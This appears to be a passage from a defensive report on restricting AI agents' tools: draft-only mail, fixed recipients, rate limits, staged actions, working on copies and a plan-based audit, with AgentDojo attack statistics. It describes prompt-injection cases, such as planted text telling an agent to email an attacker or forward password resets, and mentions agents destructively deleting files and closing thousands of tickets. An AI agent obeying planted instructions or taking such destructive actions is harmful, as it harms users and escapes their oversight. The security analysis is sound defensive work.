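A server can offer a reversible version of an action. Google's Gmail server lets an agent draft email but not send it, and Drag, which sells a rival product, found this was still true in October 2026. Veryfront lets an agent move email to the trash but not delete it permanently. Anthropic's Gmail connection also has a `trash_message` tool and no tool for permanent deletion.

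In Gmail, restricting a server's scope is a stronger safeguard than leaving out a tool. Google blocks permanent deletion for a server with the `gmail.modify` scope, even if the server misbehaves, but only the lack of a send tool keeps a drafting server from sending email.

Drafting instead of sending, and trashing instead of deleting, both rely on someone noticing the problem in time. A user may send a draft without spotting that the recipient is wrong. A trashed message can be recovered for a while, but if planted text causes the agent to trash a bank's fraud warning, the damage may happen before the user sees it.

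### Fixed recipients and rate limits

If an agent must send email unattended, the server can restrict which addresses it writes to. Considus's server records where each address first appeared. The agent may write to an address from a message's From, To, Cc or Reply-To line, but not to one that appeared only in the body or an attachment. The user can add exceptions in a settings file that the agent can't reach through the server.

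This rule stops the attack in which a planted line asks the agent to forward password-reset emails to some other address. But it treats anyone who has emailed the user as a correspondent, so the impostor who sent the fake plumber's invoice could ask for the emails in a reply, and the server would allow it. A short list of approved recipients would block that reply, but it would also block the first email to any new contact.

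For web requests, the equivalent is an outgoing proxy, which forwards requests only to approved addresses. The NSA recommends one for MCP servers. It doesn't stop an agent from leaking data through an approved site that the attacker can read. For example, an agent allowed to reach GitHub can still publish private data in a public issue there.

A rate limit caps how much damage an agent can do before someone steps in. Cloudflare recommends applying rate limits in the server, the last place where a call can be stopped before the tool runs. With a limit of 20 tickets an hour, the agent in Roe-Meschke and Johnson's story would have closed 80 tickets between noon and four o'clock instead of thousands. Rate limits do little to prevent harms that take only one call, such as emailing a password to a stranger.

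### Staging changes before they take effect

The software that runs an agent can hold back its external actions, check them together, and then release all or none of them. This check would catch a trip whose flight and hotel each fit the budget but together exceed it. *Cordon* works this way, queuing external actions until it has checked the whole sequence. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which a task takes effect only if it meets its conditions, and otherwise the system reverses or compensates for the steps already taken.

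However, circumstances may change while an action waits. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and is ready for release. Before the agent acts, someone updates the snapshot's record. Releasing the snapshot is still fine if the update is a routine audit note, but unsafe if it records a failed validation.

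The simplest safeguard compares version numbers and refuses the action if the record has changed at all, so it blocks both the unsafe case and the harmless one. Checking only the condition that matters, whether the snapshot is still valid, would let the harmless case through. But the developer then has to list every condition that matters, and an unsafe action can get through if one is missing.

Staging also works better when no later step depends on the staged action. The reply to the plumber can wait in the queue because it is the last step. But an agent that needs an airline booking reference to reserve an airport transfer can't get one while the flight booking is still in the queue.

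### Working on copies

An agent can do most file work on a copy and leave the original alone until someone accepts the result. In L3M, each agent works on its own Git branch, so people can compare its changes with the original before merging them. The runtime records every file edit in a journal. According to Eisenach and colleagues, the runtime restores the files when a person rewinds the agent to an earlier turn. They proved that any edit in the journal can be restored exactly, assuming Git returns the data it stored.

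That assumption matters because Claude Code's accident with the test folder also destroyed the file contents stored in Git. A copy protects against accidents only if the agent can't write to it. L3M gives agents no direct access to the journal, and a backup on another machine would serve the same purpose.

Rewinding can't undo anything that has left the machine, such as a web request or code pushed to a remote repository. L3M therefore lets agents take reversible actions freely and generally sends irreversible ones for review, unless a person has limited in advance what those actions can affect.

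The copy also has to be isolated from the original. The NSA recommends running each tool under the operating system's isolation features and explicitly denying access to any files or internal networks it doesn't need.

### Checking each call against the user's request

All these limits treat a tool the same way whatever the user asked for, but Shavit's audit, published in November 2026, adapts to the task. Before the agent reads anything, a language model turns the user's request and the list of available tools into a plan listing the tools the task needs, some of their arguments and sometimes their order. Ordinary code then compares each tool call with the plan. Text planted in what the agent reads can't widen the plan, because the model that writes the plan never sees that text.

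In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who is invited to a networking event. The plan contains calendar and contact lookups. The event's description includes an instruction to email an attacker. The agent tries to comply, but the audit blocks the `send_email` call because it isn't in the plan.

Shavit replayed logged runs of GPT-4o from May 2024 on 76 tasks. The audit blocks calls to tools outside the plan or out of order, and holds calls with unexpected arguments for review. The second column of the table counts both blocked and held calls as stopped.

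| What the audit checks | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks with a blocked call | Ordinary tasks with a blocked or held call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | None | None |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| Tools and arguments, but not for local reads | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25.4% |

Allowing local reads, such as searches of the user's own mail, almost halved the share of blocked tasks without increasing successful attacks. Shavit considers this the best balance. The 8.8% leaves out some of the burden, though, because the 4.3% assumes that held calls don't run. A person or another model would have to review at least one call in many of the remaining tasks.

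Shavit had a reasoning model, GPT-5.2, review the held calls. It released about a quarter of the legitimate calls and none of the 226 harmful ones, and each review took around 3.6 seconds. In the strictest version of the audit, exempting web fetches as well as local reads raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 2.0% to 5.8%.

A simpler method, a filter included in AgentDojo, did nearly as well. A model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts, and the agent sees only those. With the filter, attacks succeeded in 6.5% of runs, and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% without it. These figures come from live runs, in which an agent could find another way to finish its task. Shavit's replays couldn't show that, so they may exaggerate both the protection and the lost work.

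The results also come from an old model. When Shavit ran GPT-5.2 without any defence, none of 20 attacks succeeded, so the audit had nothing to prevent. With only 20 runs, the true success rate could still be about 14%.

The audit also doesn't catch a wrong action that fits the plan. About 61% of the steps in Shavit's plans left the arguments open because the user's request didn't specify them. For example, "Reply to the plumber" justifies a call to `send_message` but doesn't include the plumber's address, so an email to the impostor would pass the audit.

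### The mail server in four configurations

The table applies these limits to the invented mail server, assuming that the provider is Gmail and that the host also has a web fetch tool, as many do.

| | Read only | Draft only | Send with approval | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | `search_messages`, `read_message` | Those two and `create_draft` | Those three, and `send_message` after a prompt | All five, without prompts |
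| What the user gains | The agent finds the invoice, and the user writes the reply | A reply is ready to check and send | The reply goes out after one click | The reply goes out unattended, and the agent can clear out old mail |
| Planted text makes the agent's answer false | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Mail leaks through a web address | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
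| Mail leaks by email, or an email reaches the wrong person | No | If the user sends a bad draft | If the user approves a bad email | Possible |
| The same email goes out twice | No | If the user sends both drafts | If the user approves both | Possible |
| Messages disappear into the trash | No | No | No | Possible, but reversible for a while |
| What a thief could do with the token | Read all mail | Read all mail and send | Read all mail and send | Read, send and trash |

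Letting an agent only draft emails has an advantage over requiring approval for each one it sends, because no setting in the host can make a draft-only tool send email. With an approval requirement, a user may later switch on an automatic mode and forget about it.

Choosing a stricter column does not prevent false answers or leaks through web addresses. To prevent the leaks, the user has to remove the fetch tool or restrict the sites it can reach, and the host has to stop loading outside images in the agent's answers. Another approach is to keep strangers' text away from the agent. GitHub's "lockdown mode" for public repositories (GitHub, 2025) hides content written by people who don't have permission to push code. A mail server could return only messages from known contacts, though the agent would then miss enquiries from new customers.

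The table also assumes that the agent can reach the mailbox only through this server, and not through a browser logged in to Gmail.
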